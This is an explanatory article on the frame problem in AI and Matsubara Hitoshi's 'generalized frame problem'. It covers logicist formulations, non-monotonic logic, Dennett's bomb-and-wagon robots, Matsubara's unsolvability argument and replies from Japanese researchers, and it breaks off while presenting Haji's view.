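# Matsubara Hitoshi's Generalized Frame Problem

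## The original frame problem and its wider reading

The frame problem is a difficulty in artificial intelligence (AI) and the philosophy of mind about how a reasoner keeps track of what an action changes and what it leaves alone. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to write a machine's knowledge in formal logic, named the problem in 1969. The original frame problem was the technical one of how to state efficiently, in logic, what an action does not change. Philosophers and some AI researchers later used the name for the broader question of how anyone or anything picks out what matters from everything it knows.

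The Japanese AI researcher Matsubara Hitoshi (松原仁) belongs to the second group. In *Partiality of Information and Unsolvability of the Frame Problem* (1989), he and his colleague Hasida Koiti argued that humans cannot solve the frame problem either. A year later he proposed a "generalized frame problem" (一般化フレーム問題), which covers any agent that can consult only part of a vast body of information. His argument presupposes the original problem, which McCarthy and Hayes introduced with an example about a telephone call.

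### The telephone example

McCarthy and Hayes envisioned a program that would decide what to do by proving, from facts written as logical sentences, that a series of actions reaches a goal. In their notation, a situation is the complete state of the world at one instant. A fluent is anything that can be true in one situation and false in another, such as a person being at home. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p does action a in situation s.

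In the example, P wants to talk to Q and plans to look up Q's number in the phone book and then dial it. The premises look sufficient. P has a phone book that lists Q's number, and looking up a listed number leaves P knowing it. If Q is at home and P has a telephone, dialling Q's number puts the two in conversation. Both conditions hold in the initial situation, s₀.

Yet the conclusion does not follow. P dials in a later situation, s₁ = result(P, look up Q's number, s₀), so the proof needs has(P, telephone, s₁), but the premises give only has(P, telephone, s₀). A deduction is valid only if its conclusion holds in every world that fits the premises, and these premises allow a world where P's telephone vanishes when P looks up the number. Likewise, they place Q at home in s₀ but not in s₁. McCarthy and Hayes closed both gaps by adding to the look-up rule that P still has whatever P had and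 that Q is still wherever Q was. They admitted that the repair was ad hoc.

A sentence like this, which states that a given action doesn't change a given fact, is called a frame axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. Suppose one rule says that painting an object gives it a new colour, and another says that moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved from the house to the garden, we would expect it to be blue and in the garden. But the two rules only imply that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. Two frame axioms fix this by stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

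Two axioms are manageable, but the number grows quickly. With n actions and m facts there are n × m pairs, and nearly every pair needs its own axiom because most actions leave most facts unchanged. A hypothetical system with 100 actions and 1,000 facts may need up to 100,000 statements of non-change. If each action changed five facts, 500 statements would describe the changes and 99,500 would describe what stays the same. Adding one more action could require almost 1,000 more statements of non-change.

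A blanket law does not help. *Cognitive Wheels*, the 1984 essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, did much to widen the problem and also gives one of the clearest accounts of the narrow version. It considers the law that anything blue stays blue, which is false as soon as the system can paint things red. Some frame axioms also need exceptions. In an example from Brachman and Levesque (2005), when a robot drops something, an unbroken object stays unbroken provided that the robot dropped a different object or that the unbroken one is not fragile.

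### Closed and open worlds

Early programs nonetheless did well at chess, at checkers and at proving theorems. The Japanese philosopher Haji Ryo (羽地亮), in *｢フレーム問題｣の解消* ("Dissolving the Frame Problem"), attributes this to their working in closed worlds, where the list of relevant facts is complete and finite. A program can list all the facts before it acts, update those the action affects, and use the updated list for its next step. In chess, the list contains only what stands on each of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves. An ordinary move changes a handful of entries, and the program carries the rest over.

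Brute force also works in the physical world if the surroundings are bare enough. Shakey, an early mobile robot at the research institute SRI, moved about in surroundings so sterile that, as Dennett puts it, the system could get away with going through its frame axioms exhaustively. A kitchen, by contrast, is an open world, one for which no complete list of relevant facts exists, so nobody can go through them all before boiling water. Matsubara still draws a similar distinction. In a lecture at Japan's Ministry of Finance, he remarked that AI is strong where the rules are clear and the scope is limited, and that most problems in the world have neither clear rules nor a limited scope (Matsubara 2025, *人間の概念を変える人工知能*, "Artificial Intelligence That Changes the Concept of the Human").

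People close a world without noticing, so it is easy to overlook what closes it. McCarthy illustrated this with an old puzzle that Dennett quotes at length. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. An awkward solver suggests walking upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If bridges are forbidden, he proposes a helicopter, and when told the intended answer, he objects that the boat may leak. Ordinary solvers treat the puzzle as closed by convention, but the sentences that state it do not exclude these possibilities, so a logic given only those sentences cannot exclude them either.

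### Non-monotonic logic

The natural way to shorten the description is to presume that facts stay the same after an action unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. No one can list all its exceptions in advance. For example, moving an object does not usually change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. A reasoner who relies on the law must therefore be able to withdraw conclusions. Classical logic cannot express the law because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion.

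Non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, was the main attempt to supply this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a family of formal systems for everyday inference, where people conclude things tentatively and reserve the right to retract them. Applied to the telephone, a default rule might run as follows:

*If P had a telephone before an action, and nothing known implies that P lacks it afterwards, conclude that P still has it.*

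The proof now works. P has a telephone in s₀, and no known fact implies that looking up a number removes it, so P still has it in s₁ and can dial. If someone then adds that a thief took the telephone while P was reading, the rule no longer applies, and the conclusion is withdrawn along with anything that depended on it. With variables in place of P and the telephone, a single rule can replace nearly all the 100,000 axioms in the illustration.

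Around 1980 several researchers developed formal systems of this kind, including Raymond Reiter's logic for default reasoning and McCarthy's circumscription. The details proved hard, and in one small scenario, the Yale shooting problem, naive versions yield conclusions nobody would accept. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is now more or less solved. That assessment is about how much one has to write down, whereas Matsubara objected that such logics shift the burden onto how much one has to compute.

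### Dennett's three robots

Dennett's essay opens with a story about a robot called R1, which learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 chooses the action PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t) and gets the battery out before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has all the axioms it needs, including the fact that the bomb is on the wagon, but it never infers that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

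Dennett links this failure to an early shortcut, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson proposed in 1971, of assuming that an action changes only what its definition explicitly mentions. R1 in effect assumed that the bomb would stay where it was, but the bomb moved. This is the reverse of the error in the telephone example, where the logic gave no way to conclude that something had stayed where it was, and fixing that error can easily cause R1's.

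The designers respond with R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before performing it. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. R1D1's deductions are correct, but an action has endless consequences, and a rule for deriving them does not determine which to derive first.

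So the designers teach their next robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones and to ignore the latter. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and is putting each one on a list. The bomb goes off again. Because the robot tests every implication for relevance, it spends the time that ignoring the irrelevant ones was meant to save. In a passage Dennett cites, Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, similarly argues that a deductive system given axioms about relevance still produces all the unwanted theorems, plus further theorems about their irrelevance. Dennett writes that what is needed is a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows".

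The story is an illustration and cannot show that every possible design would fail, nor does Dennett claim that it does. He uses it to argue that the robots need more than better knowledge. If R1D1 had perfect probabilities for everything it could detect, it would believe with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the belief about the bomb among all the others.

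For this reason Dennett denies that the frame problem is the problem of induction, the question of what past experience entitles us to expect. The philosopher James Fetzer later argued that it is an instance of that problem, since both concern which inferences about the future are justified. His argument may fit the law of inertia, but it does not apply to the robot with perfect probabilities, which is blown up even though all its expectations are justified.

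### Relevance without a full search

The wider, epistemological reading asks how an agent can consider what is relevant without first examining everything that is irrelevant. It concerns how an agent uses knowledge, whereas the original problem concerned the notation in which a designer records it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard and must then update its stored picture of the world. The cup has moved, along with any spoon resting in it, but the teapot has not. A robot with a few dozen stored facts can check them all, but one with anything like a human's stock of knowledge would have to repeat the check every time it moved.

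Most classical programs have used what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They update the facts that the action is about and leave the rest unchanged. This takes little computation, but the program may lose track of the spoon. Which other facts the robot should check depends on its job. Taking out the cup matters for a robot making tea because it can now fill the cup, and for a robot cleaning the cupboard because the shelf underneath is now bare. To judge what is relevant, a robot must therefore first recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because recognising a context requires features already selected as relevant, and that selection depends on some broader context.

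People also overlook spoons. One reply is that a sensible agent with limited time stops searching early and accepts some mistakes. Jerry Fodor, who called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", objected that this leaves open where to stop. We also still need to explain how a system would choose what to look up. The amount of information is not the obstacle, since a search engine can find every page among billions that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, once a person has typed in those two words.

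Distinguishing the two readings resolves an apparent contradiction about whether anyone has solved the frame problem. Morioka (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Philosophy*, quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who wrote in 2016 that claims of a solution are "highly misleading". That is compatible with the logicians' success, because Morioka, like Dennett, means the wider problem. His own example is a waiter robot, which must know that a glass on a tray moves with the tray but does not need to know that friction from moving the tray will not evaporate the drink. Nobody could list everything the robot must know or everything it can ignore, yet a high school student given a few simple instructions can carry the tray and empty glass back to the kitchen.

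Some would prefer to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem. Dennett used it for the broad one, which he called "the whole pudding", a phrase borrowed from Hayes. He reasoned that solving the narrow problem may only push the difficulty into another part of the broad one. Haji reports that Matsubara also found the original definition too narrow to be useful in research on knowledge representation. Dennett also insisted that everyone faces the broad problem. A person who fetches a beer and makes a turkey sandwich relies on countless facts, such as that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and recalls hardly any of them. Matsubara asked whether people who manage this have solved the frame problem or only get by without solving it.

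Matsubara took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 1986 with work on image recognition and robots, then joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a government research institute. In a magazine column, *人生はゲームだ（前編）* ("Life Is a Game, Part One"), Matsubara (2023) recalls that he kept his research on computer shogi, or Japanese chess, in the background until he was past thirty because computer scientists in Japan frowned on games as a subject. His later laboratory at the University of Tokyo worked on games and machine creativity, and listed how to solve the frame problem among its basic questions.

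## Matsubara's definition and the argument that no finite agent can solve it

Matsubara proposed the generalized frame problem in 一般化フレーム問題の提唱 ("A Proposal for a Generalized Frame Problem"), a long essay in a 1990 book that lists McCarthy and Hayes as its other authors. Haji summarizes the problem as how to describe and process a vast body of information. It arises because the agent, whether human or machine, can consult only part of that information, a condition Matsubara and Hasida call the partiality of information. The definition does not mention logic, and it covers a person packing for a holiday as well as a robot fetching a battery.

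*フレーム問題と世界の因果的理解* ("The Frame Problem and the Causal Understanding of the World"), by Nakayama Yasuo (1998), quotes a passage in which Matsubara restates the original problem to cover both what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Even if a designer solved that problem perfectly, a robot that needed a week to draw a conclusion from the description would still have a frame problem by Matsubara's definition.

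### Description and processing

According to Haji, Matsubara traced the narrow definition to logicism, the position that a computer should represent knowledge only in formal logic and could in principle reach human-like intelligence that way. Logicists treated the frame problem as one of reducing the amount of description, or how much someone has to write down. Because using information takes time as well as space, Matsubara also wanted to count the amount of processing, or how much computation it takes to use the description. He thought non-monotonic logic had only moved the burden from description to processing.

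His example is the default M(the lamp is on). Like the rule about P's telephone, it lets a reasoner treat the lamp as on unless something has shown that it is off. This saves a great deal of description but adds processing in two places.

The reasoner first has to search earlier states for statements about the lamp to find out whether anything has overridden the default. If it later learns that the lamp was off, it also has to reconsider whatever it concluded from the assumption. For example, a robot might have inferred that the room is bright, so its camera will work there, so it can find the keys by sight. If the bulb burned out an hour ago, all three conclusions are in doubt. The robot can't just delete them, because daylight might be lighting the room, so it has to check each one for other support.

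In the hypothetical system with 100 actions and 1,000 facts, one default rule replaced nearly all the frame axioms, but an agent may still need many checks to work out which facts hold. Suppose it has performed 50 actions and has kept only its initial facts and a record of those actions. To find out whether the lamp is still on, it checks up to 50 actions. To update all 1,000 facts, it may need 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 checks.

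The agent could instead keep a current list of facts and update it after each action. If each action changes five facts, the agent makes 250 updates over the 50 actions and can then look up the lamp's state in one step. Chess programs track positions this way, and the method works as long as the agent knows everything that each action changes. But actions can have side effects that nobody listed, as when switching on a kettle blows a fuse and puts out the lamp. To catch these, the agent would have to check all 1,000 facts after each of the 50 actions, which is again 50,000 checks, just done earlier.

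Haji reports that Matsubara considered the trade-off between description and processing self-evident. This is too strong as a general claim about computing, since deleting duplicate records makes a list both shorter and quicker to search. But his practical point is still right, because counting only the axioms doesn't show whether a shorter description has helped the agent.

Circumscription, McCarthy's version of non-monotonic logic, illustrates this. It lets a reasoner assume that the known instances of a property are the only ones. In Haji's example, the reasoner knows that a, b and c are blocks. It looks for a formula Φ that is true of a, b and c and true only of blocks, and may then conclude that every block satisfies Φ. If it chooses "x is a, b or c" as Φ(x), it gets:

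*For every x, if x is a block, then x = a or x = b or x = c.*

A fourth block may exist, but the reasoner ignores it. One rule replaces an endless list of things that are not blocks. However, the rule does not supply the formula Φ, and there are infinitely many candidates to try. Haji adds that the inferences usually become enormous and that no general method computes every circumscription. Like Dennett's R2D1, the reasoner spends its time ignoring things.

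This emphasis on the amount of processing may also explain Matsubara's position on the Yale shooting problem. In that puzzle, someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at a person. The default that living people stay alive conflicts with the default that loaded guns stay loaded, and a naive logic does not determine which default should give way. Matsubara and Yamamoto (1989), in *Some Considerations on the Relationship among the Frame Problem, Non-monotonic Logic*, held that attempts to solve the puzzle have no direct relation to the frame problem. The puzzle is about which conclusion a logic permits, whereas Matsubara was concerned with how much processing it takes to reach one.

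Nakashima Hideyuki, an AI researcher who has written on the subject with Matsubara, counts the processing half as part of the original problem. His lecture slides *記号処理の諸問題と状況依存性* (2016) ("Problems of Symbol Processing and Situatedness") list exploding inference alongside exploding description under McCarthy and Hayes's version. Under an extended version, he adds that no one can write down all the preconditions of an action or infer all its effects.

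### Missing information and missing time

In their 1989 abstract, Matsubara and Hasida reject dividing the frame problem into a description problem and a processing problem. A later claim by Nakashima supports this position more than the trade-off does. In *Disembodied Intelligence – Is It Possible?* (2013), he defines intelligence as the ability to cope appropriately when information is insufficient. The definition covers go and shogi even though both players can see the whole board, because no player has the time or memory to work through every continuation. Nakashima adds in a footnote that it is impossible in principle to tell whether information or processing resources are lacking. He cites Hasida and Matsubara's *An Essay on the Design Principle of Intelligence* (1994) and a book by Hasida, and compares the point to Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine,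 for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

Suppose a robot wants to know whether the back door is locked, and an hour of inference produces no answer. Perhaps the answer doesn't follow from what the robot knows, and it should go and look. Or perhaps the answer does follow, and another minute of inference would produce it. The robot can't tell which. For first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", it is a theorem that no procedure can determine for every set of premises and every sentence whether the sentence follows.

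The claim is weaker for facts the robot has stored, because it could in principle read all of a finite memory. But with a large memory and a short deadline, it would have to act before it finished reading. An agent in this position cannot tell whether a failure is one of description or of processing.

### Complete solutions and quasi-solutions

In *人工知能と現代哲学*, the Japanese version of his paper, Morioka (2019) quotes the central passage of Matsubara's 1990 essay. In that passage, Matsubara states that no agent with finite capacity, human or computer, can ever completely solve the generalized frame problem, yet people mostly seem untroubled by it. He concludes that AI researchers should ask why people so often appear to have solved it, which he calls the problem of the quasi-solution (疑似解決). Morioka's English translation of the passage omits this term.

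Matsubara and Hasida had already argued in 1989, with several examples, that humans cannot solve the problem. An everyday case would be someone who puts a pan on the stove, goes to answer the door and forgets the pan. In their abstract, they also claim that this inability is not a limitation of human intelligence. They write that human intelligence can be flexible "thanks to the fact that they cannot solve the frame problem", and they equate failing to solve it with making occasional mistakes.

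Mistakes aren't useful in themselves, so the claim makes more sense if it is about what an agent must give up to avoid them. Suppose one agent checks every consequence and needs ten minutes per action. Another checks only the most likely tenth, needs one minute, and misses something important once in 100 actions. In an hour, the careful agent performs six actions with no mistakes, while the quick agent performs 60 with an average of 0.6 mistakes. The quick agent does better if a mistake means burnt toast, but not if it means an explosion. The quick agent can also respond when a pan is about to boil over.

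In an open world, the careful agent would never finish checking. This supports Matsubara and Hasida's view that an agent has to risk mistakes to act at all in unfamiliar surroundings. It does not show that people are flexible because they can't take in everything relevant at once. An agent that could do so would be at least as flexible as a human and would forget less.

### The argument in steps

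Matsubara's conclusion that no finite agent can completely solve the problem needs more than the fact that agents are finite. A reconstruction of the argument, in steps that are not his own wording, has four premises:

1. An agent can examine only a limited number of facts and consequences before it has to act.
2. The world is open, so more facts and consequences might matter than the agent can examine.
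3. The agent has no cheap and reliable guide that always picks out the ones that do matter.
4. Solving the problem means taking account of everything relevant, in time, in every situation.

An agent with limited capacity cannot examine everything in an open world. Without a reliable guide to what matters, it will in some situation ignore something important. If solving the problem requires success in every situation, one such failure shows that the agent has not solved it.

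Other Japanese authors make some of these premises more explicit. Citing Dennett and also Matsubara's other 1990 essay, *What is the Frame Problem?*, Nakashima describes the frame problem as the impossibility of writing down all the premises an inference needs and all the consequences of an action. In *複雑系情報処理としてのAI研究とその方法論* (2019) ("AI Research as the Information Processing of Complex Systems, and Its Methodology"), he comes close to stating the demand for guaranteed success. He defines an algorithm as a mechanical procedure that guarantees a correct result, and argues that nobody can construct one for a complex system because complete information about it is unavailable. He writes that people handle such systems well, though they are occasionally wrong.

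Haji finds that the 1990 essay also assumes representationalism (表象主義), the view that cognition comes before action and consists in manipulating symbols that stand for the world. Matsubara acknowledged this assumption in the essay. Haji accepts that a finite agent of this kind cannot always keep both description and processing from exploding, but denies that humans are such agents. Matsubara and Hasida had already argued in another 1990 article that robots without representations have the problem too, and Haji does not answer that argument.

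### Testing the argument

The conclusion does not follow from finite capacity alone. In McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example, P can find Q's number without reading the whole phone book. If the book lists a million names in alphabetical order, P can open it in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain Q, and repeat. Because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, P is certain to find Q within 20 entries if the book lists Q. Partial information is enough here because P can use alphabetical order to rule out names quickly and reliably.

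Suppose an agent has time to check 1,000 of an action's 10,000 consequences, exactly one of which is fatal. If it chooses at random, it finds the fatal one 10% of the time. If it has learned which kinds of consequence tend to be dangerous and checks those first, it might find the fatal one in 99% of cases. It would then usually survive, but with no guarantee. Over 100 such actions, if failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Raising the success rate to 99.99% lowers that chance to about 1%, but not to zero.

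A perfect guide is also conceivable. If the fatal consequence always involved something on the wagon, and only 200 of the 10,000 consequences did, the agent could check all 200 and never fail, with the same capacity as before. The argument therefore depends on whether such guides exist.

For any fixed order of checking, one can describe a situation where the fatal consequence comes 1,001st, so no fixed order works in every conceivable situation. This does not prove that such situations ever occur, and in the real world many dangerous things share noticeable features such as heat, height or speed. How reliable a guide can be is partly an empirical question. The open world still favours Matsubara to some extent, because nobody can confirm that a guide misses nothing without a complete list of what it might miss.

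Ueno Atsushi (1997), in the University of Tokyo thesis *自律システムのための状況認識と行動規則の同時学習* ("Simultaneous Learning of Situation Recognition and Action Rules for Autonomous Systems"), notes that in practice an agent has to discard much of its sensory input early. If it discards too little, it wastes effort on useless detail, and if it discards the wrong things, it loses information that the task requires. Ueno attributes the frame problem to a system trying to handle information far more complex than its capacity allows, and agrees that humans cannot solve it either. On this account, the problem depends on the gap between the agent's capacity and the complexity of its environment, so an agent with modest capacity in a bare enough room might have no frame problem.

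If solving the problem only means finding the fatal consequence at least 99% of the time, the agent with the 99% ordering has solved it, though neither the agent nor the world has changed. By a standard like that, people solve the frame problem in everyday tasks such as making tea. Matsubara could accept this and call it a quasi-solution, and he worked towards one himself. Matsubara and Hasida (1993) named this weaker aim in their title, *Causality as heuristics for a quasi-solution of the frame problem*. In 因果関係によるフレーム問題へのアプローチ ("An Approach to the Frame Problem through Causality"), also from 1993, Nakashima, Matsubara and Osawa describe causality as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that people use to bypass the problem.

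Whether humans have "solved" the frame problem thus depends partly on the standard used. It is harder to explain how people do so well when nobody has put the consequences in order for them.

### Dennett's question and Miracchi's problem

Dennett's reading of the frame problem is close to Matsubara's, and both apply it to humans. But Dennett starts from human success. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, quotes a passage in which Dennett asks, "when we think before we leap, how do we do it?" Dennett describes intelligence as partly using one's knowledge well, which does not require using everything relevant. Matsubara, unlike Dennett, first claims that no one can completely succeed and then asks why people appear to. The two questions call for much the same research.

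The philosopher Lisa Miracchi uses the name "Generalized Frame Problem" for a different question. Miracchi asks how to design a machine that uses information to behave competently at the kinds of tasks that a genuinely intelligent agent can perform reliably and effectively. Because this standard is based on what intelligent agents can do, humans meet it, whereas they and all other finite agents fail Matsubara's.

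Miracchi also argues that the traditional version of the problem is insoluble, but for a different reason. This version assumes that mental processes are identical to computational ones. Miracchi's example is the rule that a guest should bring something when a colleague invites them to dinner. The colleague may invite them by email or in conversation, and the guest may bring wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. Miracchi argues that an intelligent agent plausibly responds to what the invitation means, while a computer can respond only to the formal features that represent this meaning, and that no set of formal rules reproduces the agent's behaviour except in restricted circumstances.

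Matsubara's argument depends on limits to speed and memory, whereas Miracchi's objection would apply even to an agent without those limits. Miracchi is nonetheless optimistic that researchers will build artificial agents that perform such tasks reliably, by studying how computation, body and environment together produce intelligent behaviour. Matsubara could share that optimism without giving up his thesis, because by his standard a machine that performed as reliably as a competent human would have reached only a quasi-solution.

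## Japanese replies: partly solved, avoided or dissolved

Nakayama, a philosopher at Osaka University, said in 1998 that logicians had solved the narrow frame problem about ten years earlier. Nakashima accepted that humans cannot solve the generalized frame problem and asked how they avoid it. Haji denied that humans have the problem at all.

### The Yale shooting problem

Nakayama tests his claim on the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott posed in 1986 as a challenge to the non-monotonic logics of the time. In the problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person, A. Everyone expects A to die.

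But a logic that only assumes as little change as possible allows two histories:

| Moment | Expected history | Odd history |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Gun unloaded, A alive | Gun unloaded, A alive |
| After loading | Gun loaded, A alive | Gun loaded, A alive |
| After waiting | Gun loaded, A alive | Gun unloaded, A alive |
| After shooting | Gun loaded, A dead | Gun unloaded, A alive |

Each history contains two changes. In the expected one, the gun becomes loaded and A dies. In the odd one, the gun becomes loaded and then, for no reason, unloaded. Counting changes doesn't decide between them, so the logic cannot conclude that A is dead. Nakayama thought this was devastating because the puzzle takes only a few lines to state, while the logics that failed it were elaborate and hard to run on a computer.

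### Ranked defaults

Nakayama's own system, "reasoning with ordered hypotheses", separates facts from rules that may have exceptions. Its most general rule is that a state that holds now will hold at the next moment. For the puzzle, he adds the rules that loading an unloaded gun makes it loaded and that shooting a living person with a loaded gun kills them.

When two rules conflict, the one with the narrower condition wins. The condition "A is alive and someone fires a loaded gun at A" implies "A is alive", but the reverse does not hold, so the shooting rule outranks the rule that living people stay alive. The system derives this ranking from the conditions, and nobody has to write it down.

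Nakayama makes the system reason forward in time because the ranking alone does not exclude the odd history, where the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the shooting rule never applies. During the wait, the only rules that apply are those that keep things as they are, and nothing contradicts them, so the gun stays loaded. The system cannot withdraw that conclusion when it reaches the shot. The shooting rule then conflicts with the rule that keeps A alive and takes precedence because it is narrower, so A is dead.

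The same method handles exceptions. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways in which looking up a number might fail, such as a page missing from the book. In classical logic, each new exception means rewriting the original rule, whereas Nakayama only has to add another rule. A match normally lights when someone strikes it, but a wet match does not, and the rule about wet matches takes precedence because its condition is narrower. If some waterproof matches light even when wet, Nakayama can add a third rule for them without changing the first two.

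Nakayama checks this result against Matsubara's 1990 wording of the narrow problem. By that standard, his claim is convincing, because one rule of persistence replaces the 99,500 statements of non-change in the earlier example and gives the right answer in the case where its predecessors failed. He also rejects Dennett's complaint that non-monotonic logic does not reveal how people think, since a machine could solve the problem in some other way.

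### What the ranking costs

Matsubara objected that such logics only move the burden from description to processing. Nakayama mentions this objection in a footnote and replies that there is still much to learn from a solution of this kind. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, and his definitions suggest that the burden is considerable.

The system generates a separate hypothesis from the single rule of persistence for each state that holds at each moment. With 1,000 facts and 50 actions, that makes 50,000 hypotheses, as many as the checks in the earlier example. The system must also make sure that each hypothesis is consistent with what it has accepted so far, and in first-order logic no procedure can settle this in every case.

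When rules have unrelated conditions, none outranks another. The system then accepts a conclusion only if it follows in every order the rules could be tried, and ten such rules have 3,628,800 possible orders. Most rules about unrelated things never conflict, so a sensible program would not try every order, but it would first have to work out which rules might conflict, which is again a question of relevance.

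In 1989, every existing solution to the Yale shooting problem seemed ad hoc to Matsubara and Yamamoto. They took this as a sign that existing frameworks could represent complex knowledge only in an ad hoc way. They also called the survival of such a trivial puzzle circumstantial evidence that the frame problem is unsolvable. Nakayama's work weakens both points. His preference for narrower rules is a general principle, which also explains why a penguin does not fly although birds normally do.

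Their claim that the puzzle has no direct relation to the frame problem depends on which frame problem they meant. A contributor to Erik Sandewall's 1998 discussion *Issue 98006* wrote that any solution "had better be able to deal with" the shooting scenario. This is surely right for the narrow problem, since a logic that cannot predict A's death has not captured what persists. Their claim is more plausible for the generalized problem, which also covers processing.

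The *1997 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, records the views of philosophers who invited Nakayama to lecture that year. They agreed that non-monotonic logic can solve some simplified frame problems, but considered the problem still unsolved in the "wild" setting of real language understanding.

Nakayama sets a similar limit himself. The narrow problem presupposes that the agent can express its task in its own notation and either has the necessary information or knows how to get it. An autonomous robot must also choose its goals, rank its values and decide which action serves them best. To play football, it would have to work out what the other players want. In Nakayama's view, Dennett's version of the frame problem will remain open until someone can represent desires and intentions and connect them with beliefs.

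The ranking determines which rule applies when rules conflict, but it would not help Dennett's robot R1 identify which of its many correct predictions matter.

### Causality as a shortcut

Matsubara also worked on the shooting puzzle, although he had denied that it bears directly on the frame problem. In 1993, Nakashima, Matsubara and Osawa applied a formal version of their causal rule of thumb to the puzzle. They returned to the idea in a 1997 article, *Causality as a Key to the Frame Problem*.

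Nakayama makes the temporal order of events part of the reasoning itself, whereas the three argue that temporal order is not essential to causal relations. They say any partial ordering will do, meaning one that puts some events before others without having to rank every pair. But once a reasoner has fixed an order, it must keep to that order, even when inferring the past from the future.

Suppose we learn that A survived the shot. To explain this, a reasoner who follows the rule would presumably consider a possible cause, such as someone unloading the gun during the wait, and reason forward to see whether A would then survive, rather than work backwards from the survival.

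A causal order can reduce processing because the reasoner follows only the consequences that its causal knowledge connects to an action. Firing a gun can kill someone but has no known effect on the price of rice, so the reasoner never considers that price. The saving depends on knowing the right connections. The person whose kettle blew a fuse and put out the lamp had no reason beforehand to connect the kettle with the lamp. This limitation is consistent with the modest aim of a quasi-solution.

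### Leaving work to the environment

Twenty years later, Nakashima gave a broader account of how people avoid the problem. He argued that they leave part of the work to their surroundings, so they don't need to represent or compute everything themselves. He borrowed an example from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, in which an ant crosses rough ground just by turning to wherever walking is easier. Its path is complicated enough to make it seem clever at avoiding obstacles. The complexity comes from the ground, so examining the ant's insides wouldn't explain the path.

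The saving is easier to see in animal behaviour. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz found that newly hatched greylag geese treat the first moving thing they see as their parent. A gosling inherits something like the instruction "follow whatever moves first", so it does not need to inherit a description of an adult goose. The instruction is shorter than a description and still works if geese change their appearance over many generations. The first moving thing is usually the mother, but goslings that saw Lorenz first followed him.

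The stickleback, a small fish, uses a similar shortcut. A breeding male attacks other males that enter his territory, but Nikolaas Tinbergen found that he also attacks a piece of wood with a red lower half. According to Nakashima, this crude test is good enough because nothing else in the fish's habitat is red.

These cases bear on the third premise in the argument for unsolvability, that an agent has no guide to what matters that is both easy to use and reliable. Redness is easy to use, but it is reliable only in the right habitat, and the fish has no way of checking whether the habitat has changed. Nakashima can therefore explain why animals succeed so often without claiming that they have solved the problem.

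Nakashima makes the same point about people. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely has described predictable human errors, and Nakashima reads them as cases where people use a normally useful strategy in the wrong circumstances. He also mentions the view that depression is a defensive reaction that has gone beyond the range where it helps. Both readings are speculative. Predictable errors are to be expected from agents that rely on shortcuts, but they do not show that the shortcuts depend on the environment.

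This account fits Nakashima's definition of intelligence as coping when information is insufficient. He compares this with the roboticist Kuniyoshi Yasuo's definition of intelligence as the ability to produce behaviour that achieves goals stably in a complex, changing environment. Nakashima thinks the two definitions describe the same difficulty, because an agent's information stays incomplete when its environment keeps changing.

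His example of a system without such support is MYCIN, an early program that recommended treatments for infections. Nakashima had heard that it never came into practical use partly because it prescribed so many injections for children, with no regard for pain. Programmers could have added the fact that injections hurt, but they would then have had to add the next missing fact, and the one after that, which is the frame problem again. When a doctor sees a frightened child, the situation itself reminds the doctor that injections hurt.

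Suwa (2020), in *The notions of "frame problem" and "situated cognition"*, generalizes this connection. A computational system runs into trouble because nobody can predict what will be relevant. A person acting in a situation can notice things they had previously ignored. Suwa calls these two sides of the same coin.

This reply is weakest when the situation is new. The gosling's rule fits its surroundings because selection weeded out geese with worse rules over many generations, so in a sense evolution did the processing in advance. Someone who meets a time bomb on a wagon has no comparable history to draw on. The bomb is in plain view, which is a clue, but R1 also knew where the bomb was and still failed.

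### Haji's attempt to dissolve the problem

Haji, writing in 1997 or later, goes further than Nakashima and calls the frame problem a pseudo-problem for humans. He argues that humans do not fit the representationalist picture because perceiving is itself a form of action.

Haji starts from the way people explain everyday concepts. A person asked what "knowing" means can only give examples and end with "and so on in the same way", which makes sense only to a listener who already partly understands the concept. Circumscription cannot generally handle definitions that refer back to themselves like this. Haji concludes that the computer's frame problem lies in the circular structure of ordinary concepts. He thinks people manage such concepts because they are rooted in action.

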